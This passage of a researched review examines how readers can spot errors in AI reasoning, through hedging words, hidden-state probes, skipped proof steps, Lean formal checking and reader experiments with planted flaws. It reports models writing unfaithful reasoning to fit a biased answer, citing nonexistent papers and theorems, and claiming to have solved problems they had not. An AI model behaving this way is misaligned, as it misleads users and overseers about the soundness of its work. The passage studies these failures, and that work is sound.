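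Ordinary hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" were less informative. On Omni-MATH, the correlation between accuracy and the share of sentences with a hedge was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was weaker for both models, at −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and Claude's was too small to distinguish from zero.

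Some of the 25 words that best predicted errors, such as "four", "positions" and "called", have nothing to do with doubt. They may simply be common in the kinds of problem that the models find difficult. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues acknowledge that "stuck" and "hard" may predict errors partly for the same reason. Even so, a crude rule based on such words predicted errors better than the models' own stated confidence. The rule marked an answer wrong if its trace contained any of the five words most strongly linked to errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 0.065 and 0.085 for a cut-off on stated confidence.

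Counting hesitant words can also be an indirect way of measuring length. Devic and colleagues found that counting a single well-chosen word, most often "maybe", predicted OpenThinker2-32B's errors almost as well as trace length did. Althoubi counted expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's answers to MATH-500 and got an AUROC of 0.81. After adjusting for length, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

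Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tested whether expressed doubt predicts errors when the question stays the same. They first had GPT-4o label the behaviour in 15,282 traces from 15 small models. With all questions pooled, text-only models were right 13.9 percentage points less often when they expressed doubt. They then had Qwen3-4B answer 250 mathematics problems eight times each. For the reasoning version of the model, attempts at the same problem were equally accurate, to within a percentage point, whether or not they expressed doubt. For the ordinary version, attempts that expressed doubt were still 9.4 points less accurate.

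Training may explain the difference. Expressions of doubt appeared in 25–85% of responses from reasoning models, depending on the model type and benchmark, but in 4–28% of responses from the other models. If a model habitually writes "wait, maybe", the phrase is weak evidence that a particular answer is wrong.

The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B was right 26.7 percentage points more often when it revised an earlier step than when it revised nothing on the same problem. This is consistent with Hassid and colleagues' count of changes of direction if one successful correction helps but hundreds of fresh starts suggest that the model can't find a solution. However, GPT-4o had the correct answers when it labelled the traces, which may have influenced what it counted as a correction.

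On other tasks, hesitant wording may help predict wrong answers independently of length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that hedging was more frequent in wrong reasoning traces on the H-ARC puzzles, even after adjusting for length and the particular puzzle. It found no clear difference on a second task.

### Traces without any doubt

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, found that answers were right more often than average when the visible reasoning contained no hedging. They collected 5,455 answers to multiple-choice questions from seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 1,384 answers without hedging were right 96% of the time, while the models' overall accuracy was about 80%.

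Many of those questions were probably easy, so a lack of hedging may add little for a reader who already knows how hard the question is. It also doesn't indicate whether the explanation is faithful, since Claude expressed no doubt when it falsely described carrying the 1.

Hedging alone was a poor reason to reject an answer. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that a reader who flagged every answer that contained a hedge would catch about 95% of the wrong answers but also flag about 70% of the right ones. Most of the flagged answers would be right. Pandey and colleagues did better by also counting words that suggest checking, such as "verify", because a model that expresses doubt may go on to resolve it. Their ratio of hedging to checking had an average AUROC of 0.75, against 0.70 for length. Ordinary readers don't have the word lists this ratio relied on, which a computer compiled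 separately for each model from 90 of that model's traces.

### Comparing the text with the model's internal states

A language model may contain signs of error that don't appear in its visible text. As it processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. A probe is a small statistical formula that uses those numbers to estimate something, such as whether the answer will be wrong. Researchers fit the probe to traces whose outcomes they know, then test it on new ones. Kirin compares it to a stethoscope because it picks up the computation from outside, without asking the model anything.

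Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on mathematics problems from MATH-500, mainly with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model without special training in reasoning. A probe that used the hidden state at the end of the trace predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.95, while a classifier that used only the text reached 0.59. The model's stated confidence differed little between wrong and correct traces, averaging 4.55 and 4.87 out of 5.

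The gap between 0.95 and 0.59 exaggerates the difference between the text and the hidden states, because the text classifier was given only the first step of each trace. A probe limited to the first step scored 0.79. The text classifier was also a simple one based on word frequencies, and the first steps contained almost no hedging. On new problems, the probe scored 0.96 with Qwen2.5-3B but 0.74 with the larger Qwen2.5-7B.

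The text predicts errors much better when it is a complete trace from a reasoning model. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3 on hard mathematics problems. The probe scored 0.81 with both, while a classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.78 and 0.77. Kirin likewise found that a language model trained to predict errors from the first 48 tokens of reasoning did about as well as a probe on the same tokens. A computer could therefore get most of the probe's information from the text, but neither experiment tested whether people could.

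Even access to the hidden states leaves many errors undetected. Subhnil and colleagues' probe flagged every trace it rated as less than 50% likely to be right, but it missed 81% of the larger model's failures in which a single step had made the right answer unreachable.

Yuan and colleagues' probe shows that the model's hidden states contain information about errors. The model may never use that information, so the finding doesn't support their description of the model as concealing what it knows. They tried four ways of using the signal to improve the model's answers, and none helped enough to be useful.

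### What remains in a summary

Most users see only a summary, which hides the length of the trace and much of its hesitation. In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, 35.4% of the summaries contained no hedging, compared with 17.7% of the full traces. The summaries and full traces came from different models, so summarising may not explain the whole difference.

The hedging that remained in the summaries was still informative for two of the three models that returned them. When a summary had no hedging, the answer was right 98% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Only 7 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 775 summaries had no hedging, and 4 of those 7 answers were right, so learning to trust unhedged summaries from Claude would have been little help to a reader using Gemini.

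A short reasoning trace is becoming harder to interpret, even for users who can see the full trace. Newer models can solve hard problems with little written reasoning, a change Constantin's September 2026 article describes in OpenAI's Astra. A few lines on a difficult question may therefore be all the model needed to write.

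## Skipped steps in mathematical proofs

Reasoning can also be short because a step is missing. Mathematics is the best place to study this third sign, the logic leap, because someone can identify the step missing from a proof and then settle whether it is true. In an argument about a lease or a fall in sales, people may not agree on which steps were needed.

### A compression and a gap

Some skipped steps in proofs are compressions, which leave out something true and routine. Others are gaps, where the argument depends on something nobody has shown. This invented proof contains one of each.

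Claim: for every whole number n greater than 1, n² × (n² − 1) is divisible by 24.

1. n² × (n² − 1) equals n × (n − 1) × n × (n + 1).
2. Of the consecutive numbers n − 1, n and n + 1, at least one is divisible by 2 and one by 3, so the whole product is divisible by 6.
3. The product is also divisible by 4.
4. Since it is divisible by 4 and by 6, it is divisible by 24.

Line 3 is a compression. It looks weakest because it gives no reason, but the reason is easy to supply. If n is even, n × n is divisible by 4. If n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so their product is divisible by 4. These two cases cover every whole number.

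Line 4 gives a reason similar to the one in line 2. Both rely on an unstated rule that a number divisible by two others is divisible by their product. The rule works for 2 and 3, which share no factor, but fails for 4 and 6, which are both even. For example, 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. The claim itself is false, because n = 2 gives 4 × 3 = 12. A reader who tried n = 3, 4 and 5 would get 72, 240 and 600, all divisible by 24, and might well stop checking.

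A skipped step is a compression rather than a gap if someone can supply it on request and it holds in every case. Line 3 passes this test and line 4 fails, but a reader who only looked for conclusions without reasons would have flagged line 3 and accepted line 4. Asking a chatbot for the missing step does not settle the matter, because the reply is new reasoning that also needs checking and may confidently state the false rule.

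### A shortcut to the right answer

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for gaps in AI solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very hard competition for North American undergraduates. They chose 215 problems whose answers are difficult to guess and kept only the solutions that reached the right answer. They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet answer eight yes-or-no questions about individual steps, including whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction and whether the solution ever acknowledged it. The researchers reviewed the flagged solutions by hand.

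One example comes from the 2024 exam, which asked for every positive whole number n such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ for some positive whole numbers a, b and c. The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, got there in these lines:

1. n = 1 works, for example with a = 3, b = 2 and c = 2, because 6 + 6 = 12 = 4 × 3.
2. For n = 2, trying a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2 gives 2 + 12 = 14 = 4 × 3.5, which doesn't work.
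3. "After careful examination of the constraints", there are no solutions for n = 2 or above.
4. So the only answer is n = 1.

In line 1, c should be 3, but anyone can correct this error from the sum beside it. Line 2 correctly rules out one choice of a and b. Line 3 then dismisses infinitely many other choices, and infinitely many other values of n, based on a check that the solution doesn't include.

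The missing step happens to be true. For n = 2, the equation is 2a² + 3b² = 4c², and a square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 3. The term 3b² leaves no remainder, so 2a² and 4c² must leave the same one. But 2a² can leave only 0 or 2, and 4c² only 0 or 1, so both leave 0, and a and c are divisible by 3. Then 2a² and 4c² are divisible by 9, so 3b² is too, and b is also divisible by 3. Dividing a, b and c by 3 gives a smaller solution of the same equation. Repeating this would produce ever smaller positive whole numbers without end, which is impossible. A similar argument with 2 in place of 3 covers every n ≥ 3.

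A mathematician could supply the missing step on request, but only by solving most of the problem. The test of whether a step can be supplied therefore needs a limit on how much work that may take. Professional referees already apply such a limit.

The table gives the share of each model's correct solutions that contained such a shortcut.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
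| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 18.8% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking: 4.4% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3.7% | R1: 1.2% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 72B: 8.7% | QwQ 32B Preview: 2.4% |

For the Alibaba models, Arcuschin and colleagues seem to have divided each model's count by the other model's number of correct solutions. Using the totals in the paper's text, the rates would be about 24% and 1%. Either way, the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts in all three pairs.

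Because these solutions all had correct answers, the rates can't show whether a shortcut makes a wrong answer more likely. In a small follow-up, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet make two more attempts at each problem on which it had used a confirmed shortcut. It reached the right answer in 5 of the 17 new attempts that used a shortcut and 8 of the 9 that didn't. Attempts with shortcuts were therefore wrong more often on these problems, though 26 attempts are few and the researchers had picked problems where shortcuts were likely.

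In a separate chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged a step clearly illogical in all 13 of its solutions with a confirmed shortcut. Arcuschin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is aware of such errors. But it also flagged 40 of its other 56 correct solutions, which makes its judgments less useful for finding gaps. Its false-alarm rate was about 71%, unless many of those solutions contained shortcuts that the main check had missed.

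### A missing premise and the reversed question

A reader can also expose a missing premise in the answer to an ordinary question by trying the premise on another case. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the Ajay River, in India, is not south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina is in the Southern. Asked in a separate chat whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it again answered no, on the grounds that the two places are on different continents, so neither is meaningfully south of the other. The second answer needs the premise that "south of" applies only within a continent, but the first answer compared places on different continents.

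Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs, about topics such as the length of books, the release dates of films and the location of towns. In each pair, the correct answer was yes to one question and no to the other. Each model answered every question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other, and if its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no to questions of that type.

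| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, long thinking | 0.25% |
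| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking | 0.04% |

According to the researchers, the wording of a question makes a model lean towards yes or no, and the model then writes reasons to fit. Reversing a question may instead change which facts the model recalls. In many pairs, the stated facts did change, such as a film's release date. But in a typical model, about 18% of the unfaithful pairs had the same facts and a different argument, as in the river example, and faulty recall can't explain those.

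The length of the reasoning did not help identify these pairs, as its correlation with unfaithfulness was 0.009. Each reply also looks coherent on its own. A user can ask the reversed question in a new conversation, but one try may not reveal the contradiction. In 200 attempts at each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to one question 99% of the time and to its reverse 63% of the time, so a user who asked each once would have seen the contradiction about six times in ten.

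### What expert graders found in 2025

Users can't check a proof by asking the question in reverse, so someone has to read it. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had four experts grade AI solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Each expert had been on their country's International Mathematical Olympiad team or had reached the last stage of selection for it. The best of eleven models, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0, and none of the others scored above 2.0.

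Those scores are out of date, since AI systems scored 100% on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, but the graders' notes are still a useful catalogue of gaps. Faulty logic was the most common failure. OpenAI's o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" and did not prove it. Another model, Flash-Thinking, was asked to prove a result about all polynomials of a certain kind. It worked through only the ones with roots 1, 2, 3 and so on, then claimed the result for all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited papers that the graders could not find, including one with an emoji in its title.

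Clear writing was not a reliable sign of a correct proof. The graders praised o3-mini and o1-pro for clear, logical presentation, but these models scored only 0.9 and 1.2 out of 42. In nearly all the solutions, good or bad, the model ended by claiming to have solved the problem. AI graders also did badly, even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution. When o3-mini marked its own solutions, it gave them an average of 19.5 out of 42.

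### Referees for research problems

Research problems are a harder test because only specialists can tell whether a proof works. *First Proof* (2026), which launched a project of the same name, posed ten questions from mathematicians' unpublished work and stated that a human expert must assess the answers. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the project's organisers found some of the first AI solutions nearly impossible to vet.

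For the next round, the organisers recruited 30 specialists. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that four AI systems produced 39 proofs for ten new problems. Two or three referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. Seventeen proofs passed, 3 needed major revisions, and the editors rejected 19.

Not all 22 failures were convincing. In at least five, the model described its solution as partial, and in two others it tried to prove a false statement. The referees repeatedly noticed that the more convincing failures gave meticulous detail on the routine parts and very little on the hardest step.

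ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which passed on five problems and failed on five, is a good example. On a geometry problem, it quoted a theorem that was essentially what it had to prove, attributed it to a paper that contains no such theorem, and deduced the result in a few words. On another, it explained the easy material clearly and at length, then covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph about "standard arguments". On a third, it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty, so the step failed. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing this error.

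Referees flagged an incorrect citation in all five of ChatGPT's failed proofs and in two of the five that passed. The sample is tiny, but it suggests a more specific check than looking for skipped steps. A reader can open the source the model cites at the hardest point of the proof and see whether it contains the claim. The reader still has to know which point is hardest and understand the source.

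The referees also limited how much work a missing step could leave to the reader. A proof needed only minor revisions if they were sure that a mathematician in the field could fix the gap without anyone having to review the fix. Otherwise, it needed major revisions. One referee was puzzled by a step that turned out to follow immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks, and that proof passed. In another proof, the model wrote that a key fact was in the literature when it was not. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. They debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions, and it was eventually rejected. Even specialists who agree that a proof has a gap can disagree about how serious it is.

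The referees read the proofs at a two-day meeting, where they could ask one another questions, so the search for gaps took days at most. Repairs can take longer. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair a proof whose approach was sound.

By October 2026 the systems had improved. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round GPT-6 Astra solved 7 of 10 new problems. ProofCouncil, an academic team's software that calls Astra and other models many times and checks their work, solved 9. Every proof from a system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, had major errors. This time the referees scored correctness and exposition separately, and about a third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative marks for exposition, so at least some of its correct proofs must have been hard to read. In 2025 wrong proofs had been clearly written,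 so judging proofs by their clarity would have misled readers in both years.

### What a proof checker does and what it leaves to the reader

Those two-day meetings each dealt with a few dozen short proofs. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) call the "Proof Dump" in *On mass-produced math*. Specialists can't referee papers that quickly. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* had already raised the possibility that subtly wrong AI proofs could overwhelm the people able to check them.

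For 42% of the problems, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A small program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and results already proved. It rejects any step that doesn't, however persuasive the proof is.

Lean would reject line 4 of the invented proof about 24. Its library has a rule that a number divisible by two others is divisible by their product, but only if the two share no factor. To use the rule, the author must prove that they share no factor, which is easy for 2 and 3 but impossible for 4 and 6. Lean would also reject line 3 until the author added the even and odd cases or called an automatic procedure that finds them. The author therefore has to supply every missing step, and Lean accepts only steps that hold in every case.

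One result from the October release is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the zeta function. This function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and the points where it equals zero govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's model proved that none of these points has a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines. The statement also uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for rigging. To find out whether the theorem is true, a reader can read those nine lines and let the computer check the proof.

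The reader still has to check whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Suppose someone wants to express the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. They write that there are infinitely many pairs of different primes p and q for which p − q is at most 2. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 101 is 0 and the pair 3 and 101 qualifies, as does every other pair with the smaller prime first. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of this statement, but that proof would not establish the twin prime conjecture.

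A valid proof can prove the wrong theorem. In First Proof's second round, one system proved a weaker theorem than the one posed, and Lean's kernel could have accepted a formal version of that proof even though it didn't answer the question. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tests AI checkers on proofs from First Proof, therefore adds a separate step to check whether a proof addresses the assigned problem. According to Leech and colleagues, as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 of the release's proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for new mathematics.

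One remedy is to finalize the formal statement of a problem before any AI attempts a proof. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 problems associated with Paul Erdős, all open as of August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them, and each has a formal statement in Lean that an AI system must prove or disprove. An expert then has to check each statement only once, however many proofs follow.

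## An experiment with 800 readers and one planted flaw each

Outside mathematics, no proof checker rejects a missing step, so readers have to notice it themselves. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, November 2025, revised 2026) measured how often they do. In the experiment, 800 people in the United States judged an AI's reasoning about a moral question. The researchers planted the flaws, so they knew which texts had one and what it was.

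Each participant saw one image with a short description, a few steps of reasoning and a verdict, such as "morally wrong". They said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the response. In about half of the cases the verdict was wrong, meaning that it differed from the consensus of the annotators who had labeled the scenarios.

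### How the researchers planted the flaws

OpenAI's GPT-4V, which accepts images, wrote the original reasoning. The researchers instructed it to describe only what the image showed or the text stated, and to skip no critical step. They read all 800 chains of reasoning and had the model rewrite any that failed their checks. An AI judge then rated how much the verdict depended on each sentence, and the researchers used those ratings to choose what to alter.

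A made-up case illustrates the three kinds of flaw. Suppose the image shows a man crouching beside a bicycle outside a station.

1. The man is cutting through the bicycle's lock.
2. The bicycle belongs to someone else.
3. Taking another person's property harms them.
4. So the action is morally wrong.

The researchers would make an omission by deleting a sentence such as line 2 and editing the surrounding text to hide the gap. They would make a contradiction by reversing that sentence, so that the bicycle was the man's own in line 2 but still someone else's in line 3. They would make the third flaw, usually called a hallucination, by adding a plausible detail that neither the image nor the description supports, such as an owner shouting from across the road.

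An AI judge checked that each altered text had the intended flaw and no other, and two people rechecked a sample of 120. About a quarter of the participants saw reasoning with no planted flaw.

### What readers flagged

The table shows how often readers reported an error, and their average ratings.

| Reasoning | Flagged | Flagged, verdict right | Flagged, verdict wrong | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
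|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4% | 27% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

Omissions were by far the hardest flaw to catch. When a step was missing, 39.4% of readers flagged the text, but probably fewer noticed the omission. Participants only answered yes or no, so some may have objected to something else. Judging by the clean texts, about 15.5% would have flagged the text anyway. The other 23.9% came from the 84.5% who would not have, which suggests that about 28% of readers noticed the omission itself, compared with 63% for contradictions and 60% for invented details.

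The verdict affected trust much more than the reasoning did. With clean reasoning, average trust was 4.45 when the verdict was right and 1.97 when it was wrong. Removing a step the verdict depended on lowered trust by only about 0.4. Readers also flagged clean reasoning far more often when the verdict was wrong, which suggests some of them reported an error because they disliked the conclusion.

Some of those flags may have been justified, though, because a wrong verdict must come from at least one false premise or invalid step. The 4% for right verdicts is therefore a better measure of false alarms than the 27% for wrong ones.

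Moral questions may also exaggerate the verdict's influence. Most people have an opinion on whether a man should cut the lock off a bicycle, but a tenant asking about a lease often has no opinion on the answer and might pay more attention to the argument.

Among readers who saw flawed reasoning, those who flagged it gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who didn't gave an average of 3.12, close to the rating for clean reasoning. Noticing a flaw may lower trust, but distrust may also make people look for flaws. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the researchers could randomly assign who saw a flaw but not who noticed it.

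Park and colleagues also counted readers who missed the flaw and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or higher. These readers made up 27.5% of those who saw an omission, 14.5% of those who saw a contradiction and 13.0% of those who saw an invented detail. Omissions misled more readers than contradictions did because more readers missed them. Among readers who missed the flaw, the share who gave a high rating was similar in both groups, at slightly under half.

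### How often a flag would be right

The researchers gave flawed reasoning to about three quarters of the participants, but AI reasoning is probably flawed less often than that. Suppose a reader meets 100 pieces of reasoning, of which 20 contain an omission and 80 are sound. At the rates in the experiment, the reader would flag about 8 of the 20 flawed pieces and 12 of the 80 sound ones, so only about 39% of the flags would be right. If the 20 flawed pieces contained contradictions instead, the reader would flag about 14 of them, and about 53% of the flags would be right.

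The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a text is sound. The reader in this example would leave about 80 texts unflagged, 12 of them with an omission. An unflagged text would therefore have a 15% chance of containing an omission, compared with 20% before the reader looked at it.

Flags are much more likely to be right when the verdict is right. With the same base rate of one in five, about 66% of flags would be right if all the verdicts were right, but only 31% if they were all wrong. Readers don't know in advance which verdicts are right, but they know which ones they agree with. A problem they find in the reasoning for a conclusion they accept is probably worth taking more seriously than one they find in the reasoning for a conclusion they reject.

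### Whether the missing steps were really flaws

One objection to the experiment is that some of the missing sentences were too obvious to need stating. Deleting line 3 of the bicycle example, which explains that taking someone's property harms them, would only compress the argument, since every reader can supply that premise. Deleting line 2 would leave a more serious gap, because the man might have lost the key to his own lock. If many of the planted omissions were like the deletion of line 3, it was reasonable for readers not to flag them.

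Park and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that readers who treat a step as too obvious to mention may accept it without asking whether it is justified, so the risk remains even when the omission was harmless. This reply is only partly convincing, because nobody can question every unstated premise, and a reader who accepts a true one has made no mistake.

The researchers chose sentences on which the verdict depended. But an argument often depends most on something that everyone takes for granted, so a missing sentence wasn't necessarily worth stating. The researchers' reviewers gave the same judgment on 96.6% of the clean texts, and most of their disagreements were about borderline omissions. When the researchers excluded borderline cases, omissions were still among the strongest predictors of misplaced trust.

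Another problem is that the missing sentences came from reasoning the researchers had already checked against the image and description. A reader who silently filled the gap was usually adding something the researchers had accepted as true. The experiment therefore shows how often people notice a missing step, but not how often they notice that the missing step is false. The error in the earlier proof about divisibility by 24 was a false unstated rule.

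The wording of the question may also have lowered the hit rate. The question was about factual or logical errors, so a reader could notice that the reasoning never established who owned the bicycle and still answer "no", because every sentence was true. The slightly lower trust ratings for omissions fit this explanation, but they could also mean that a few readers noticed the gap and lost a lot of trust.

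### Confident wording

The experiment is also relevant to the advice about smooth reasoning, because the researchers varied how certain the text sounded. They wrote hedged, neutral and confident versions of nearly the same length by changing words such as "might" and "definitely". Readers flagged 50.4% of the hedged texts, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their trust hardly differed, averaging 2.56 for hedged texts and 2.70 for the other two.

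Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to detect errors. They describe the percentages for each tone as averages over the three kinds of flaw, but these percentages seem to include clean reasoning too. The flagging rates for the three flaws average about 58%, higher than the rate for any tone. Including the clean texts lowers that average to about 48%, close to the 46% average across the three tones.

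This matters because a confident tone could lower the overall rate either by hiding real flaws or by making people less willing to flag anything, including sound reasoning. The made-up figures below illustrate both cases, assuming that three quarters of the texts in the experiment are flawed. The last column gives the share of flags that would be correct if only one text in five were flawed.

| Case | Clean texts flagged | Flawed texts flagged | All texts flagged | Flags that would be right |
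|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 20% | 60% | 50% | 43% |
| Confident tone hides flaws | 20% | 50% | 42.5% | 38% |
| Confident tone discourages all flags | 11% | 53% | 42.5% | 55% |

The last two rows have the same overall rate, but a flag is less informative than before in one and more informative in the other.

Readers flagged fewer real flaws in confident texts, with the largest drop for omissions. The appendix also reports that when the verdict was wrong, readers detected fewer flaws in confident texts than in neutral ones. These results make it unlikely that the whole effect came from sound reasoning. But the appendix gives results by tone only for the three kinds of flaw. Without the false-alarm rate for each tone, it is unclear whether confident wording made readers worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning or just more reluctant to flag reasoning as flawed.

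The effect is also imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the margin of error, overlap considerably, running from 40.9% to 53.2% for neutral texts and from 34.6% to 46.7% for confident ones. But a statistical model that accounted for the scenario and the kind of flaw found an effect that would be unlikely to arise by chance. Under that model, a reader with a 50% chance of flagging a neutral text would have an estimated 38% chance of flagging the confident version. The breakdown by flaw is weaker evidence. Only about 67 people saw an omission in each tone, so those rates could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction.

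Relaxing when a text sounds certain did not serve readers well in this experiment, but it could work moderately well with some chatbots. The researchers assigned the tone at random, so it gave no information about whether the reasoning was sound. Outside the experiment it may give some, since Pandey and colleagues found that answers were right more often than average when the reasoning contained no hedging.

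### AI checkers on the same task

Readers who doubt they would notice a missing step might ask another AI to check the reasoning. Park and colleagues tested this with six models that accept images, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Omissions were the hardest flaw for the models to catch, as they were for readers. Depending on the model, they caught 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of invented details.

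Repeating the check didn't solve the problem of missed omissions. The researchers ran the check five times on 50 texts with each kind of flaw. The checker identified contradictions every time and invented details 95.6% of the time, but omissions only 28.4% of the time. It missed 58% of the omissions in all five attempts.

Changing the instructions helped much more, as a comparison of three prompts shows.

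| Instructions to the checker | Clean texts flagged | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Invented details found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| Identify which flaw is present, given definitions of the three kinds | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Check in particular for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

Given general instructions that matched the question put to the human readers, the checker found more contradictions and invented details than the readers did, but it found fewer omissions and raised more false alarms. When the instructions defined the flaws, the checker found 79% of omissions, up from 31%, with no increase in false alarms. When told to look for a missing premise, it found 90% of omissions but also flagged half of the clean texts.

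Suppose again that one text in five contains an omission and the rest are sound. The checker's flags would be right about 28% of the time with the general instructions, 50% with the definitions and 31% with the instruction to look for a missing premise. This last prompt, the most specific, finds the most omissions, but most of its flags would be false. It could be useful to someone who wants a list of premises to examine and is willing to reject many of them. The definitions work better for someone who only wants to know whether an argument is sound.

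These results also suggest that the human readers might have caught more omissions if someone had told them what an omission was. The experiment gave them no definitions, so their 39.4% shows how people perform unprompted and is not an upper limit.

### How common omissions are in real AI reasoning

Park and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 as a checker to estimate how often models leave out steps on their own. They collected explanations from the same six models for 200 scenarios and had the checker label the flaws. Omissions were the most common flaw, at roughly 56–68%.

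The paper describes this range as a share of all the explanations, which is hard to reconcile with a follow-up test using the same kind of prompt, where only 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations contained any flaw. The two results are consistent if 56–68% is the share of *flawed* explanations that had an omission. In that case, about one in seven of GPT-5.2's explanations had an omission.

Even one in seven may be too high. For this task the checker used definitions of the flaws, and with those definitions it had wrongly flagged 20% of the clean texts in the experiment. So it might have flagged almost 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations even if very few of them had flaws. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to rely only on visible or stated information and to admit uncertainty, the share it flagged fell to 19%, below the checker's false-alarm rate.

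The ranking of the flaws is better supported than the percentages. Two people reviewed a sample of the labels and reached 92% agreement. Omissions were again the most common flaw in a separate set of 300 hand-labelled explanations from four models.

The base rate is uncertain, and it strongly affects how often a reader's flag would be right. If 60% of explanations had an omission, a flag would be right about 79% of the time. That would fall to about 30% if one in seven had an omission, and to about 10% if one in 25 did.

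### Bad logic in deceptive explanations

Readers could fail to report a flaw in an argument but still find the argument less convincing. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* by measuring belief instead of error reports. In their study, 589 people in the United States each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw feedback from an AI and could revise their answer.

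Some participants saw only a label marking the headline as true or false. Others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. About half of the feedback was deceptive, meaning that the label was wrong and any explanation supported it.

Much of the harm came from the wrong label alone. Without an explanation, people who saw a wrong label rated false headlines 0.71 points higher than people who saw the right one. Explanations widened this difference by 0.32 points. For true headlines, a wrong label alone lowered belief by about 1 point, and explanations widened the difference by about 0.4.

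Danry and colleagues then compared logically valid explanations, which would guarantee that the label was correct if they were true, with invalid ones. For false headlines, deceptive feedback raised belief by 0.92 points when the explanation was valid. When it was invalid, the feedback still raised belief by 0.57 points, more than a third less. Validity made no significant difference for true headlines, or in a parallel experiment in which 610 people rated trivia.

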